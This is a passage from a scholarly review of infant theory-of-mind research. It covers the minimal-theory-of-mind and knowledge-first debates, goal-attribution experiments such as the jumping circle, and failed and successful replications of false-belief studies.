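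Butterfill and Apperly proposed a test for infants that uses a puppet with two faces, each visible from a different side. An agent sees one face before the puppet goes behind a screen. The infant, but not the agent, then sees the puppet turn round and learns that it has two faces. The puppet comes out with its other face towards the agent, and leaves. The agent has reason to think that this was a second puppet and that the first is still behind the screen, so it makes sense for her to reach there. An infant who tracks only registrations should find the reach puzzling, because the agent has just watched the only puppet leave.

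Scott and Baillargeon described their penguin experiment as a test of beliefs about identity, but Butterfill and Apperly disagree. The infants may have expected the woman to take the visible penguin to be the solid kind, assume that a penguin of the other kind was always around, and conclude that one was under the opaque cover. This reasoning is about which *kind* of penguin is where, and doesn't require her to mistake one individual for another. Zawidzki makes much the same point, which seems right, although the observer now has to track registered properties as well as places, an extension that Butterfill and Apperly explicitly allow.

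If infants passed the puppet test, that would be strong evidence against the view that they have only a minimal theory of mind. Failure would be harder to interpret. Zawidzki cites evidence that even five- and six-year-olds have trouble with a task involving an eraser that looks like a die. They tend to think that a puppet who has only seen the object will treat it as an eraser. Children who pass ordinary false-belief tests often fail problems like this, so an infant's failure might show only that problems about identity are difficult.

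Minimal theory of mind also has trouble explaining how infants treat information that people get from others. In another experiment, a ball was moved from a box to a cup without an agent seeing it. Eighteen-month-olds expected her to look in the cup if someone told her the ball was there, but in the box if the person only said they liked the cup. She had not encountered the ball in the cup, so under the basic definition of registration, she still registered it in the box. Adding a principle about testimony would fix this, but if supporters keep adding principles, registration will become harder to distinguish from belief, except in cases of mistaken identity.

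### Knowledge before belief

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, argue that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. If so, young infants might be able to represent only what others know, as some researchers have concluded is the case for other primates.

The claim also matters to philosophers, because many of them have analysed knowledge as belief that meets further conditions. Antilici (2024), in *Knowledge First*, recounts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's observation that if the concept of knowledge contained the concept of belief, children would have to acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem to do the opposite.

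Looking times could show whether infants of a given age attribute beliefs or track only knowledge and ignorance. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues explain in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* that an infant who understands only that the agent doesn't know the object's location should have no firm expectation about where the agent will reach. Such an infant should look about equally long at either reach, instead of longer at the reach to the real location.

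A defender of the ignorance account could try to explain longer looking at the correct reach by adding that infants expect ignorant people to get things wrong. Scott and Baillargeon tested this by putting both penguins under opaque covers, so that the woman could not tell which was which. Infants looked for about the same time whichever cover she reached for, so they did not seem to assume that ignorance leads to error. If infants reliably expect a mistaken agent to go to one particular wrong place, the agent's ignorance alone does not explain that expectation.

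Evidence that infants attribute false beliefs would not refute the claim that they attribute knowledge first. Baillargeon and colleagues also think that infants can reason about knowledge and ignorance before false belief. They and the knowledge-first theorists could agree about the order and still disagree about when infants begin to attribute beliefs.

### Behaviour rules and low-level effects

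Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants might use the rule that people search for a thing where they last saw it. As *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* explains, an infant could apply such a rule to visible behaviour alone. Infants are good at picking up statistical patterns in speech, and might learn patterns in behaviour the same way.

Leslie replied that three-year-olds do not follow any such rule when they say Maxi will go to where the chocolate is. But three-year-olds sometimes *look* towards the empty location while giving the wrong answer aloud. Ruffman and Perner think the children may use the rule to guide their eyes and something else to answer questions. Early mentalists also have to explain why children look towards one place and name another.

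Perner and Ruffman considered an even simpler explanation, that infants associate a person with an object and a place and look longer at a new combination. Baillargeon and colleagues respond with cases in which the familiar combination is the same but infants look for different lengths of time. If an agent repeatedly grasps one object, infants look longer when she switches to another, but only if she could see the other object earlier, since otherwise her earlier choices reveal no preference.

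Cecilia Heyes argued in 2014 that perception, attention and memory could explain the infant results without any social understanding. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, which disputes her account, identifies two assumptions in it: that children look longer at new arrangements of actions and objects, and that a striking event, such as the agent's return, can disrupt their memory of what happened just before. On this account, an infant who forgot that the keys had moved would find a reach to the shelf new and surprising, whatever the woman believed.

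This account can explain many results individually, and researchers can test it by checking what infants remember. In a control experiment with the penguins, infants did remember where the two-piece penguin was. The account would also be hard to defend if two groups of infants saw the same final events and remembered them equally well, but their looking differed only because they had earlier learned different things about what the agent could see.

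### Can any behavioural test exclude a rule?

A sceptic can argue that no behavioural test will ever rule out behaviour rules. In any such test, the infant sees one thing, such as the woman leaving the room, and forms an expectation about something else observable, such as where she will reach. The sceptic can always write a rule that links the two directly, and can add a new rule whenever infants pass a new test. Butterfill and Apperly take the argument to its limit by imagining a demon who knows everyone's past behaviour and every regularity in it, and so could predict what we will do without considering our minds.

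This is logically correct, but infants lack a demon's powers and have had little time to learn. Since a belief links many sources to many actions, an infant who represents it can apply what they learn about one action to the others. For example, a light in the hall might show which room the keys are in, and an infant might have seen a woman use it only to decide where to search. Now the light is out of date, and her son asks her where the keys are. If the infant expects her to send him to the wrong room, a learned rule linking the light to searching cannot explain that expectation. An infant who thinks she bases her belief about where the keys are on the light could expect this without further learning.

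The sceptic could propose a broader rule, that people always act as if an object is where it was according to their latest information. But to use this rule, the infant must keep a record of where the object is according to each person's information, update it from many sources, and use it to predict many kinds of action. The sceptic has then accepted a state that stands between what the agent saw and what she does. On one influential definition, theory of mind begins with such states.

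This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it does not show that infants represent beliefs. Registration also links what an agent sees to what she does, so the argument supports minimal theory of mind as much as early mentalism. Tests involving mistakes about identity are a better way to choose between those two accounts.

It is unclear how much of the needed variety infants have shown. Buttelmann (2014) points out that the rule about where people last saw things applies mainly to tests in which an object changes place, so tests of other beliefs are important. The testimony experiment helps because its agent should search somewhere other than where she last saw the ball. But different experiments usually test different infants, and the argument requires one infant to handle many combinations. Powell and colleagues considered whether results might be mixed because some infants understand false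 beliefs and others do not, but found no evidence of such a difference.

Some of the evidence does not involve predicting behaviour. In one study, infants spent less time looking at an object that unexpectedly turned up behind a screen if another observer had wrongly expected it to be there. A rule about what the observer will do has no obvious bearing on what the infant should expect to see. Butterfill and Apperly also cite scrub-jays. Jays that had stolen food from others later moved food they had hidden in front of an onlooker, but jays that had never stolen rarely did. Both groups had been watched in the same way, so a simple rule about onlookers would not explain the difference.

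### What each account predicts

In the table, an infant watches an agent who wants an object that is in one of two places. An ignorant agent has no information about which place it is in, and "no firm expectation" means the infant should look about equally long at a reach to either place. Teleology in perspective has two rows because its predictions change at around age four. The row for behaviour rules uses only the rule that people search for something where they last saw it.

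| Account | True belief | Ignorance | False belief about location | False belief about identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early mentalism | Real place | No firm expectation | Where she thinks it is | She acts on her mistake |
| Enhanced teleology | Real place | No firm expectation | Where her recent information places it | Success only if her recent information is enough, without considering how she thinks of the object |
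| Teleology, before about four | Real place | Real place | Real place | She acts on the facts |
| Teleology in perspective, later | Real place | No firm expectation | Where it would be if she were right | She acts on her mistake, once the child can reason within her view |
| Minimal theory of mind | Real place | She will not act to get this object | Where she last encountered it | She acts as if she knew there was one object |
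| Knowledge before belief, until belief develops | Real place | No firm expectation | No firm expectation | No firm expectation |
| Behaviour rules | Where she last saw it, which is the real place | No firm expectation | Where she last saw it | No prediction without a further rule |
| Low-level effects | Longer looking at whichever reach seems newer | The same | The same, after any forgetting | The same, after any forgetting |

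## Infant experiments on goals and efficient action

The accounts in the table differ mainly over agents who are ignorant or mistaken. Most assume that infants can read the goal of an agent who knows the relevant facts. The first evidence for this came from the jumping circle experiment that led Csibra and Gergely to propose the teleological stance.

### The jumping circle

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, reported the original experiment, which tested 12-month-olds. The infants repeatedly watched the small circle jump the barrier. The experimenters then removed the barrier and alternated two test events. The small circle either made the same jump over empty space or went straight to the large circle, which the infants had never seen it do. The infants looked longer at the jump, although a preference for novelty would have made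 them look longer at the straight path.

A control group saw the same jump and the same test events, but while these infants were getting used to the jump, the barrier stood behind the small circle and blocked nothing. They did not look longer at the jump in the test, so a general preference for jumps cannot explain why the first group did.

The 1995 paper presented the result as evidence that infants can judge whether an action is rational, which they must be able to do to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Taking that stance means explaining something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, objected that the infants had attributed only a goal to the circle. When a pursuer turns left because its target has turned left, we don't need to suppose that the pursuer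 *believes* turning left will help. They argued that most such adjustments follow automatically from perceiving that the situation has changed.

Csibra and Gergely themselves soon proposed an interpretation that did not involve beliefs, so this part of the dispute faded. The two sides still disagreed about efficiency. The Premacks thought it absurd to require rationality for having a goal, since agents can pursue goals irrationally. They asked whether infants would attribute a goal to a ball that jumped higher than it needed to, or to a little man who cleaned his glasses as he walked. A strict principle of efficiency does seem to give the wrong answer in some of these cases. But the Premacks had no explanation for the results of the control group, which had also watched the circle go repeatedly to the same target. They said that no theory could predict which paths would lead infants to attribute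 a goal, but the principle of efficiency does predict the difference between the two groups.

### Younger infants and unfamiliar agents

Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, found the effect at nine months but not at six. They also found that infants expected efficient action even when they had not seen an object start moving by itself, contrary to the popular idea at the time that infants need this cue to look for goals. Self-movement still seems to help, as Csibra reports that 12-month-olds are more likely to attribute goals to objects that move on their own than to objects that something else has launched.

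The failure at six months may have been due to the display. In Csibra's *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), a box approached its goal in slightly different ways, all of them efficient, and 6.5-month-olds did attribute a goal to it. The paper concludes that variable behaviour is the most important cue. This makes sense, because an object that reaches the same place by several routes is more likely to be heading for that place than one that always takes the same path, which may be unable to move any other way.

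Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, asked whether infants recognise goals through their experience of how bodies move. In one event, an arm bent around an obstacle in a way that no human arm could. In another, it moved objects out of the way unnecessarily before reaching its target. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, six- to eight-month-olds looked longer at the inefficient action than at the impossible one. The arm that moved extra objects gave infants more to watch, which might explain some of the difference. The result is still some evidence against the view that infants understand a reach by matching it to movements they know.

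In experiments from 2003, 12-month-olds inferred an unseen goal and an unseen obstacle. In the first experiment, a large ball chased a small one but had to detour around a gap that was too narrow for it. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still made the detour than if it followed the small ball through. Another group saw the small ball stop after both balls had left the original scene. These infants looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it stopped alongside. Csibra notes that Wagner and Carey have since replicated this result.

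In the second experiment, infants looked longer when the screen lifted to reveal an empty space than when it revealed an obstacle. This is hard to explain by visual interest, because the empty space had less to look at.

Infants also seem to judge the actions of real hands by their efficiency. In a study by Woodward and Sommerville that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer if the hand touched the same box as before, which no longer held the toy the hand had taken. In a control condition, the toys had been in front of the boxes, so opening a box did not help the hand reach a toy. Infants in this condition formed no expectation about which box the hand would touch.

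### Three-month-olds and the cost of a reach

Babies start picking things up at four or five months. If they learn about goals by pursuing their own, younger babies should not be sensitive to whether someone else's reach is efficient. The sticky-mittens studies appeared to confirm this, since three-month-olds passed the tests only after practising with the mittens. But the effects of practice were oddly narrow. Trained infants attributed goals to another person only if she wore the same mittens and touched the same objects. But they also became sensitive to detours around barriers, even though their training had included no barriers.

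Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) suspected that untrained infants already understood something about efficient action but could not make sense of lifting. A ball's weight and the force of a grip are invisible, so a three-month-old may not understand how a hand gets a ball to move. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* reports five experiments in which 152 infants watched a woman reach over a barrier and then, with the barrier gone, reach either directly or along the old curved path. In some versions she picked up a ball, and in others the ball lit up when she touched it, which makes the effect of her action easier to see.

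| What infants first saw | Infants | Looking at curved reach (seconds) | Looking at direct reach (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Bare hand picks up ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Ball lights up when touched | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Ball lights up when touched, but the barrier is behind it | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Ball lights up without contact, after a short delay | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
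| Repeat: ball lights up when touched | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Repeat: ball lights up without contact | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

Infants clearly looked longer at the inefficient reach when the barrier had originally been in the way and the hand seemed to light up the ball. This preference disappeared when the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later. The results were weak when the hand picked up a ball. Infants who saw a bare hand looked longer at the curved reach, but their preference did not differ reliably from that of infants who saw a glove.

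These results are more convincing than most in the field because Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a design registered in advance, and the researchers running the repeat did not know which events an infant was seeing. The results are strong evidence against the idea that infants must act on objects themselves before they can notice that other people's actions are inefficient. They do not show how infants get this ability, since a three-month-old has already spent many hours watching people.

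Slightly older infants may also be sensitive to efficiency when they watch someone being fed. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* measured pupil dilation as four-month-olds watched rational and irrational ways of feeding someone. The infants distinguished the two without first being shown rational examples. But babies see feeding often, so they may have learned how it normally goes without considering what would be efficient.

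### From effort to value

In 2017, Liu and Spelke reported that six-month-olds expect an agent to take the least curved path available when obstacles rule out a straight one. This suggests that they can judge one detour to be more efficient than another. The three-month-olds' results do not show this, because those infants only compared a detour with a direct reach.

In another study that year, Liu, Ullman and colleagues found that when an agent makes more effort to reach one object than another, ten-month-olds infer that it values the first object more. We reason about people in a similar way. Someone who walks a mile for a coffee presumably thinks it is worth at least the walk.

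To make this inference, infants must go beyond the three elements of Csibra and Gergely's original scheme. In that scheme, a goal is just an end state, and no goal has more value than another. An infant who assigns different values to goals can predict which of two an agent will choose and when the agent will give up. Adults would call this value the strength of a desire, but infants could treat it as a fact about the agent's behaviour, such as how much effort it will put into reaching each object, without thinking about the agent's mind.

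Infants notice how dangerous an action is, as well as how much effort it takes. In *Dangerous Ground*, one-year-olds were sensitive to the danger of an agent's actions even though those actions always turned out well.

### Goal or preference?

In the best-known alternative to the jumping-circle design, the agent reveals a goal by choosing between objects. In a 1998 study, Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand repeatedly grasping one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Infants as young as six months looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the other toy than when it went to the new place for the same toy. They did not do this when an inanimate object made similar movements.

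Csibra points out that infants could pass this test by linking a hand to the toy it grasps, without seeing the reach as a way to get the toy. The jumping-circle design avoids this problem because infants must relate the movement to the obstacle. Studies of infants aged 3.5 to 12.5 months found another puzzling result when they left out the second toy. Infants who first saw an agent approach the only object present showed no expectation about which object the agent would go for after a new one appeared.

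Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon, who first reported this result, explained it in terms of preference. An agent that goes to the only object available has a goal, but has not shown that it would choose that object over another. When a second object appears, infants therefore have no basis for predicting which one the agent will choose. On this view, Woodward's infants had learned which object the person preferred.

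Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, thought this would make goal reading almost useless, because the options in a room change all the time. An infant who has seen one animal chase another should still have some idea of what will happen next when a third animal turns up. They suggested that infants in the one-object studies had never attributed a goal. An agent that goes straight to a lone object makes no choice, and with no obstacle in the way, its path gives little evidence that it has adapted to get there.

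To test this, they showed nine-month-olds a red block approaching a single object. For 16 infants, the block had to go around a wall. For another 16, it took the same roundabout path with no wall. The object then moved to the other side, and a new object took its place.

The infants who had seen the wall looked at the block for 10.8 seconds when it went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. Without the wall, the times were 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups knew equally little about whether the block would prefer the new object, so that lack of information cannot explain why only one group formed an expectation.

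Another group of infants saw the detour with a short wall, to test whether infants had taken the wall itself to be an object that the block was rejecting. They looked for 7.6 seconds when the block went to the new object and 9.7 seconds when it went to the old one, so the presence of a wall alone was not enough to explain the earlier result.

The groups were small, and the analysis of the main comparison left out 19 other infants. If the result holds up, infants can expect an agent to keep pursuing a goal even when they don't know the agent's preferences. They may still use preferences in some cases, and the study on effort and value suggests that they do by ten months.

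Some of the one-object studies included a second object that the infant could see but the agent could not. Infants did not treat the agent's behaviour as a choice there either, so they apparently took account of what the agent could see. That is a simple epistemic state, though the agent only lacked information and did not hold a false belief.

### Looking ahead to the path instead of the goal

All this evidence comes from how long infants look, or how their pupils respond, after they have seen something happen. If infants use goals to predict actions, we might expect them to look towards the goal before the agent gets there. Cannon and Woodward reported in 2012 that 11-month-olds do. The infants saw a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. The toys then changed places, and when the hand started to move and stopped halfway, the infants looked ahead to the toy it had grasped before. But Daum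 and colleagues, using an animated fish, found that nine- and 12-month-olds looked to the goal's old location. Only three-year-olds and adults looked to the object the fish had approached before.

Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (*Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, 2019) tried to find out which difference between the two studies mattered. They began with the fish display and changed it step by step until it closely matched Cannon and Woodward's. They tested 144 12-month-olds in five experiments, and a second laboratory tested another 104 people, including 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. Infants did not follow the goal to its new location in any of the experiments.

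Inattention doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, before the toys changed places, infants looked ahead to the correct toy four times as often as to the other one. After the change, they looked ahead to the old location 51 times and to the goal 28 times. Removing a screen that had briefly hidden the fish brought the figures closer, to 47 and 37. When a human hand replaced the fish, infants still looked more often to the old location, 65 times compared with 45 for the goal. The last two differences were not statistically significant. The study's title claims that infants "anticipate paths and not goals", but the evidence that they don't anticipate goals is stronger than the evidence that they anticipate paths.

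FORRT's replication atlas, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published studies, lists this as the only replication of Cannon and Woodward and records it as a failure. Other studies of looking ahead also have inconsistent results. Fifteen-month-olds took longer to look ahead to a goal than to a familiar location, and two-year-olds in a similar study did not reliably look ahead to either.

One explanation is that infants represent goals but are too slow to use them before the action ends, particularly when they have just got used to looking somewhere else. The slowness of the 15-month-olds fits this explanation well. Another explanation is that infants don't represent goals at all, and that the looking-time results have some other cause. The failed replication is a good reason to doubt that infants under one can use a goal to guide their gaze. It is weaker evidence against the jumping-circle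 results, because the agents in the replication chose between two objects and never had to get around an obstacle.

### Could infants be responding to something simpler?

Kunin and colleagues provide the broadest evidence against the suspicion that looking times reflect only noise or visual novelty. In 62 of the 76 studies they analyzed, infants looked longer at the unexpected event, and on average they looked about 25% longer. Correcting for possible publication bias reduced the effect from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.23 by one method and 0.17 by another, but did not eliminate it. The effect was about as large in studies of agents as in studies of physical objects, and it was no smaller in designs like the jumping circle, where the expected event looks newer than the unexpected one.

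Their strongest evidence comes from differences between individual infants. Infants who got bored with the original event more quickly then looked longer at new sights, as expected if they had taken in what the event looked like. However, they did not look longer at unexpected events. This is hard to explain if infants respond to unexpected events only because those events look new.

The analysis covers 33 papers, including several by Liu and by Hernik and Southgate. It does not include the original experiments with the jumping circle, the 2003 experiments or Woodward's 1998 study, so it supports the method and the later work more directly than it supports the classic findings. An average also can't rule out a simpler explanation that applies to a particular design.

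A reviewer suggested to Liu and colleagues that infants might look longer because they notice that something has vanished from the agent's path. Infants would then be comparing the scene with what they remember, and would not need to expect an efficient action. The usual control does not rule this out, because its barrier stands behind the agent or the object and is never on the path. Noticing the missing barrier is not enough by itself, since infants who saw the ball light up without contact had also seen the barrier disappear, and they showed no preference. But infants might pay attention to barriers only when an action has an obvious effect.

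The suggestion explains the other experiments less well. When infants expected to see an obstacle behind the screen, nothing had vanished, because they had never seen an obstacle there. The suggestion also doesn't explain why six-month-olds would expect the least curved of several paths when the obstacles are still present. Anyone accounting for these results without using the principle of efficiency at all would need a different explanation for each.

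The evidence for a simpler explanation is stronger for another well-known finding. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported that 14-month-olds often copied an adult who switched on a light with her forehead, but rarely did so if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The infants seemed to reason that she used her head only because her hands were busy. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed instead that infants copied less when something distracted them. The researchers varied how eye-catching the surroundings were in each condition and got the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. This result weakens the case that infants use efficiency to decide what to copy, but it does not bear directly on the looking-time studies.

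### Agents that are never wrong

Even if infants expect efficient action in all these displays, the displays cannot show whether infants attribute beliefs, because the agents are never mistaken about anything relevant to their actions. The circle jumps when there is a barrier and should go straight when there isn't. Infants will expect this whether they relate the circle's movement to the barrier itself or to what the circle *believes* about the barrier.

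The same problem affects the studies of cost. *Dangerous Ground* gives the example of a child running along a cliff edge with a parent chasing them. We assume that the parent accepts the danger because the child matters so much, and that the child doesn't know about the danger. An observer who inferred value from cost alone would conclude that the child badly wants something at the edge. To avoid this error, the observer has to consider what the child knows.

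A small change to the jumping-circle experiment could test whether infants attribute beliefs or only goals. After several jumps, the small circle could leave the scene, and the barrier could disappear while it was away. An infant who considered only the small circle's goal and the real situation should expect it to go straight to the large circle when it returned, while an infant who thought it falsely believed the barrier was still there should expect it to jump.

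## Infant experiments on knowledge and false belief

To test whether infants consider what someone knows or believes, researchers have to let that person miss something. Several teams did this between 2005 and 2010 and reported that infants took the person's mistake into account. Later attempts to replicate these findings have succeeded more often with some methods than with others.

### The first positive findings

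In one version of Onishi and Baillargeon's 2005 experiment, a toy watermelon slid along a track to the other box while the woman was behind opaque doors. Each 15-month-old saw her reach only once. Powell and colleagues estimate from the published graph that infants who saw her reach to the watermelon's real location looked longer by about 1.4 standard deviations. That is nearly five times the average effect that Kunin and colleagues found in looking-time studies. A real effect could be that large, but this was a small study, and small studies often overestimate effects.

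In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds look to where a mistaken person will search before she reaches there. In their films, a woman stands behind a panel with two windows and watches a bear puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes below. A light and a sound then signal that she is about to reach through a window. In the test, a ringing phone makes her turn away, and the puppet takes the ball out of the scene before she turns back. Because the ball is gone, an infant who considers only her goal and the real situation has no reason to look at either window.

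The test had two versions. In one, the woman saw the puppet move the ball from the left box to the right box before she turned away, so she should search on the right. In the other, the puppet moved the ball after she turned away, so she should search on the left. An infant who just looked at the ball's last position would get the first version right and the second wrong. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 infants and analysed data from 20, ten in each version. Most of them looked to the correct side.

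In 2010, Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported that what a bystander had reason to expect behind a screen affected how long seven-month-olds looked when the screen came down, even when the bystander was wrong. If the finding is sound, infants register other people's false beliefs long before they can talk. The finding does not show that they can use those beliefs to predict actions.

### Looking ahead to where a mistaken person will search

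Southgate and Csibra later joined a team that repeated the 2007 experiment using almost the same films. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that the team tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest and excluded 70 of them, mostly for inattention. As in the original study, the main analysis kept only infants who had looked to the correct side in the second warm-up trial, when the woman knew where the ball was. This left 49 infants, of whom 22 looked to the correct side when she had a false belief, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

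In the 2007 study, 20 of 31 infants passed the warm-up, and the team now thinks some of those 20 may have looked to the correct side by chance. If so, the original analysis included infants who were not predicting anything. The team concluded that the 2007 effect "is not reliable" and that researchers should stop citing it as evidence that children this young attribute false beliefs. It also called its own null result "uninterpretable" because barely half of the infants in that study passed the warm-up.

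Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski's *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind* reports a failure in Hamburg that is easier to interpret. The researchers showed the same films to 24-month-olds after two extra warm-up trials. This time 65% looked to the correct side in the trial used to decide which infants to include. In the first test trial, 71% of 14 infants were correct in the version where the ball's last position gave the right answer, compared with 13% of 16 infants in the other version. The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce so large a difference. This is the result we would expect if infants looked at the ball's last position and ignored what the woman had seen.

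Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) also tried to repeat this kind of finding in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, and the two-lab team lists their study among the failures. Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues followed children over time and found that they did not look ahead in line with false beliefs at two or three but did at four, which is about the age when children begin to pass the spoken task.

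In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy counted 65 published and unpublished replication studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. According to a manuscript in Zimmer's dissertation, failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes with every method. The count did not estimate effect sizes, so it is only a rough guide.

People can also make predictions that don't show up in their anticipatory looking. In a 2016 study by Wang and Leslie, adults looked ahead correctly if the object had left the scene, but not if it was still there in a new place. Adults can surely work out where a mistaken person will search in both cases. Other versions of the 2007 films have produced belief-based looking in adults, apes and monkeys, and the failures with two-year-olds do not invalidate those results.

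### Looking longer at what a mistaken person does

Powell and colleagues adapted Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment for infants of 17 to 20 months, with a toy tomato in place of the watermelon. The 43 infants in their first version looked for 21.0 seconds when the woman reached where she had left the tomato, and for 18.3 seconds when she reached where it really was. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it was in the opposite direction from the one Onishi and Baillargeon found.

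They then asked Onishi and Baillargeon for advice. The two suggested hiding the woman behind doors instead of a curtain, so that infants could be surer that she had not seen the tomato move. They also suggested having a visible person move the tomato, because in the first version it had seemed to move by itself, and infants might have thought the woman knew that it could. Powell and colleagues made both changes and tested 79 more infants, who looked for 18.1 seconds at the reach to the empty box and 16.5 seconds at the reach to the tomato. The difference was again no larger than chance would produce.

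Roughly equal looking fits the view that infants track only knowledge and ignorance, but we would also expect it if the infants had lost track of the events. A version in which the woman saw the tomato move would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Powell and colleagues did not run one.

Several other laboratories found that infants in their second year expect a person who knows where an object is to reach for it there, but expect nothing in particular from a person with a false belief. Powell and colleagues think 18-month-olds in general probably behave this way. Researchers have reported a similar pattern in macaques.

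Dörrenberg and colleagues found some evidence for the more generous view. They filmed a new version in which the agent reached either to where he should have thought the ball was or to the other place. Two-year-olds looked longer at the reach that didn't fit his belief, but only if they saw that reach first. In the first trial alone, when his belief was false, looking times did not differ between the two reaches, but pupil size did. Infants' pupils widened by about 11% when he reached for the ball's real location, compared with 4% when he reached where he thought it was.

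Pupils widen with arousal and attention. The films of the two reaches were identical, so differences in brightness can't explain the result. Reading only goals and reality can't explain it either, because an infant who did that should be more surprised by a reach to the empty place. But the comparison included only 25 infants, and Dörrenberg and colleagues, who were the first to report such an effect, interpret it cautiously.

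### Helping someone who is mistaken

How infants help another person can also show what they think about her. David Buttelmann and colleagues (2009) tested children of 16, 18 and 24 months with an adult who pulled at a locked box that no longer held her toy. The children fetched the toy from the other box more often if she had not seen it moved than if she had. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) say the children apparently attributed different goals to her depending on what she had seen.

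Powell and colleagues point out that the children need not have attributed a false belief. A child who realises only that the adult doesn't know where her toy is might think she is searching for it and would try any box. Beate Priewasser and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes even less. An adult who watches someone move her toy and neither protests nor goes after it probably doesn't want it very much. Her behaviour alone gave children who saw this reason to think that she wanted the box open for its own sake.

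Priewasser and colleagues then added a third box that was always empty. The adult did not see the toy being moved, and she pulled at this third box. A child who thought she believed her toy was in the first box should conclude that she wanted the third box open, since pulling at it would be a strange way to get the toy. Instead, children tended to fetch the toy. This fits the teleological explanation, but it fits equally well if children thought she was ignorant of the toy's location and searching at random. Someone who thinks children attribute beliefs could reply that the children assumed she had forgotten which box she used, but nothing in the experiment supports this.

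The basic helping result has held up fairly well. Of the 94 infants Powell and colleagues tested, 59 went first to the box with the toy and 35 to the box the adult was pulling at. The original study also found that more children went to the toy than expected by chance. But Powell and colleagues tested only infants whose adult had not seen the toy being moved. In Priewasser's study, slightly more than half of the children fetched the toy even when the adult had seen it being moved, so some of the 59 may simply have preferred the box with a toy in it. Dörrenberg and colleagues also mention a study of 18-month-olds that adapted the helping task and did not get the original result.

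### Telling, fetching and judging

In the helping task, children interpret a puzzling action after they see it. Knudsen and Liszkowski asked whether children would also step in before someone made a mistake. Powell and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with 16 two-year-olds and 16 three-year-olds. A man put a toy in one of four containers and left. Someone moved it while he was either out of sight or watching from the door. He then came back, said he wanted the toy, and took 30 seconds to walk to the table.

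Two-year-olds pointed or spoke to tell the man where the toy was an average of 2.2 times if he had missed the move and 1.0 times if he had seen it. The averages for three-year-olds, who usually fail the spoken false-belief task, were 1.5 and 0.7. This is some of the best evidence that young children take account of another person's ignorance, because a child who expected the man to go straight to the toy's real location would have equal reason to tell him in both cases. But the children did not need to know which container he would open, so the result does not show that they attributed a false belief to him. The samples were also small, and the difference in how many children told him anything at all was not statistically significant at either age.

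PsyPost's *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds* reports a newer positive result. Tibor Tauzin and colleagues concluded that infants recognise when a partner has false information or none, and "actively try to help" by supplying the missing information. An infant who helps both kinds of partner has noticed that what the partner knows falls short of the facts, but may not distinguish a false belief from ignorance.

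A request can better distinguish reading goals from attributing beliefs. In a 2010 experiment by Southgate and colleagues, an adult puts two unfamiliar objects in two boxes, and someone else swaps them while he is out. He then indicates one of the boxes and asks for the object inside by a made-up name. A child who realises he means the object he left there should bring it from the other box. Dörrenberg and colleagues could not reproduce the finding that children do this. In the first trial, two-year-olds chose the indicated box at similar rates whether he had missed the swap (63% of 32 children) or had seen it, which made the indicated box correct (71% of 28).

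Judging someone by her intentions can also require understanding her false beliefs. Adults don't usually blame a child who recycles a classmate's bag without knowing that there is a cupcake inside. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reported that toddlers similarly preferred an agent that meant to make a toy available to someone who wanted it, even though the agent was wrong about where the toy was and failed. Toddlers who judged helpers only by where the toy really was would have no reason for this preference. Ignorance alone is also unlikely to explain it, because a helper who lacks information hasn't shown which toy it means to offer. The experiment also tests an effect of belief that rules about where people search don't cover, so an independent replication would be more valuable here than for most of the other tasks.

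Children's understanding of words for knowledge may also begin earlier than spoken false-belief tests suggest. Zimmer tested 199 toddlers aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months, and found that even the younger group distinguished "know" from "think" in their looking behavior, preferring the speaker who was certain. However, a child can know which speaker is more reliable without understanding how the other could be wrong.

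### Do the measures agree?

If these tasks all measure the same ability, a child who does well on one should tend to do well on the others, as happens with spoken false-belief tasks. Dörrenberg and colleagues gave 66 two-year-olds tasks with four measures: anticipatory looking, looking time, pupil size and responding to a request. They found no systematic correlations in how children dealt with false beliefs. Looking time did correlate with pupil size, but both were measured as the children watched the same events.

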